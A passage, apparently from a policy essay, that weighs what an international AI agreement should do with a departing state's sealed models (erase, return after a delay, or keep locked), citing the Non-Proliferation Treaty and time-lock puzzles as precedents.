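| Erase every sealed model | A state with a weak model, or with a hidden copy | Leading states have the most to lose |
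| Keep every model locked | A state that can do without its sealed model | States fear that rivals will hold their models hostage |

Returning the models makes it easiest to persuade a leading developer to seal one, but it gives that developer's government a reason to leave the agreement as soon as the model would be useful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar weakness. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, kept the nuclear facilities it had built up as a member, and tested a weapon in October 2006. Returning every model at once would also restart the competition at full speed during whatever crisis had ended the agreement.

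Erasing all the models avoids this, but lets a state with a mediocre model destroy its rival's excellent one by leaving. The parties could instead erase only the models of the state that leaves. This rule fails against a state that kept a plaintext copy, because that state would lose nothing by leaving, and the honest members would have no way to know the copy existed.

Continued lock is the only one of the three that needs no action when the custodians may no longer be talking to each other. It also preserves the chance of a later settlement. But thieves could still target the encrypted files, which fewer inspectors would be watching, and a group that still had a quorum could open the models of a state that had left.

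One possible compromise is to return a departing state's model after a delay of, say, five years. If the compute needed to match the model fell by a factor of three each year, anyone could by then match it with 1/243 of the original amount, so the state would gain little by leaving. If the agreement had stopped research into better methods, the old model would still be valuable, and the delay would have to be much longer.

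The departing state would also have to trust its former partners to keep the promise. A time-lock puzzle avoids the need for such trust by hiding a key behind a long calculation that adding computers cannot speed up. But the delay is hard to predict. Ronald Rivest of MIT published a puzzle in 1999 that was supposed to take about 35 years, but Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. Also, if a puzzle contained the file key, the custodians could not erase the model without finding and destroying every copy of the puzzle.
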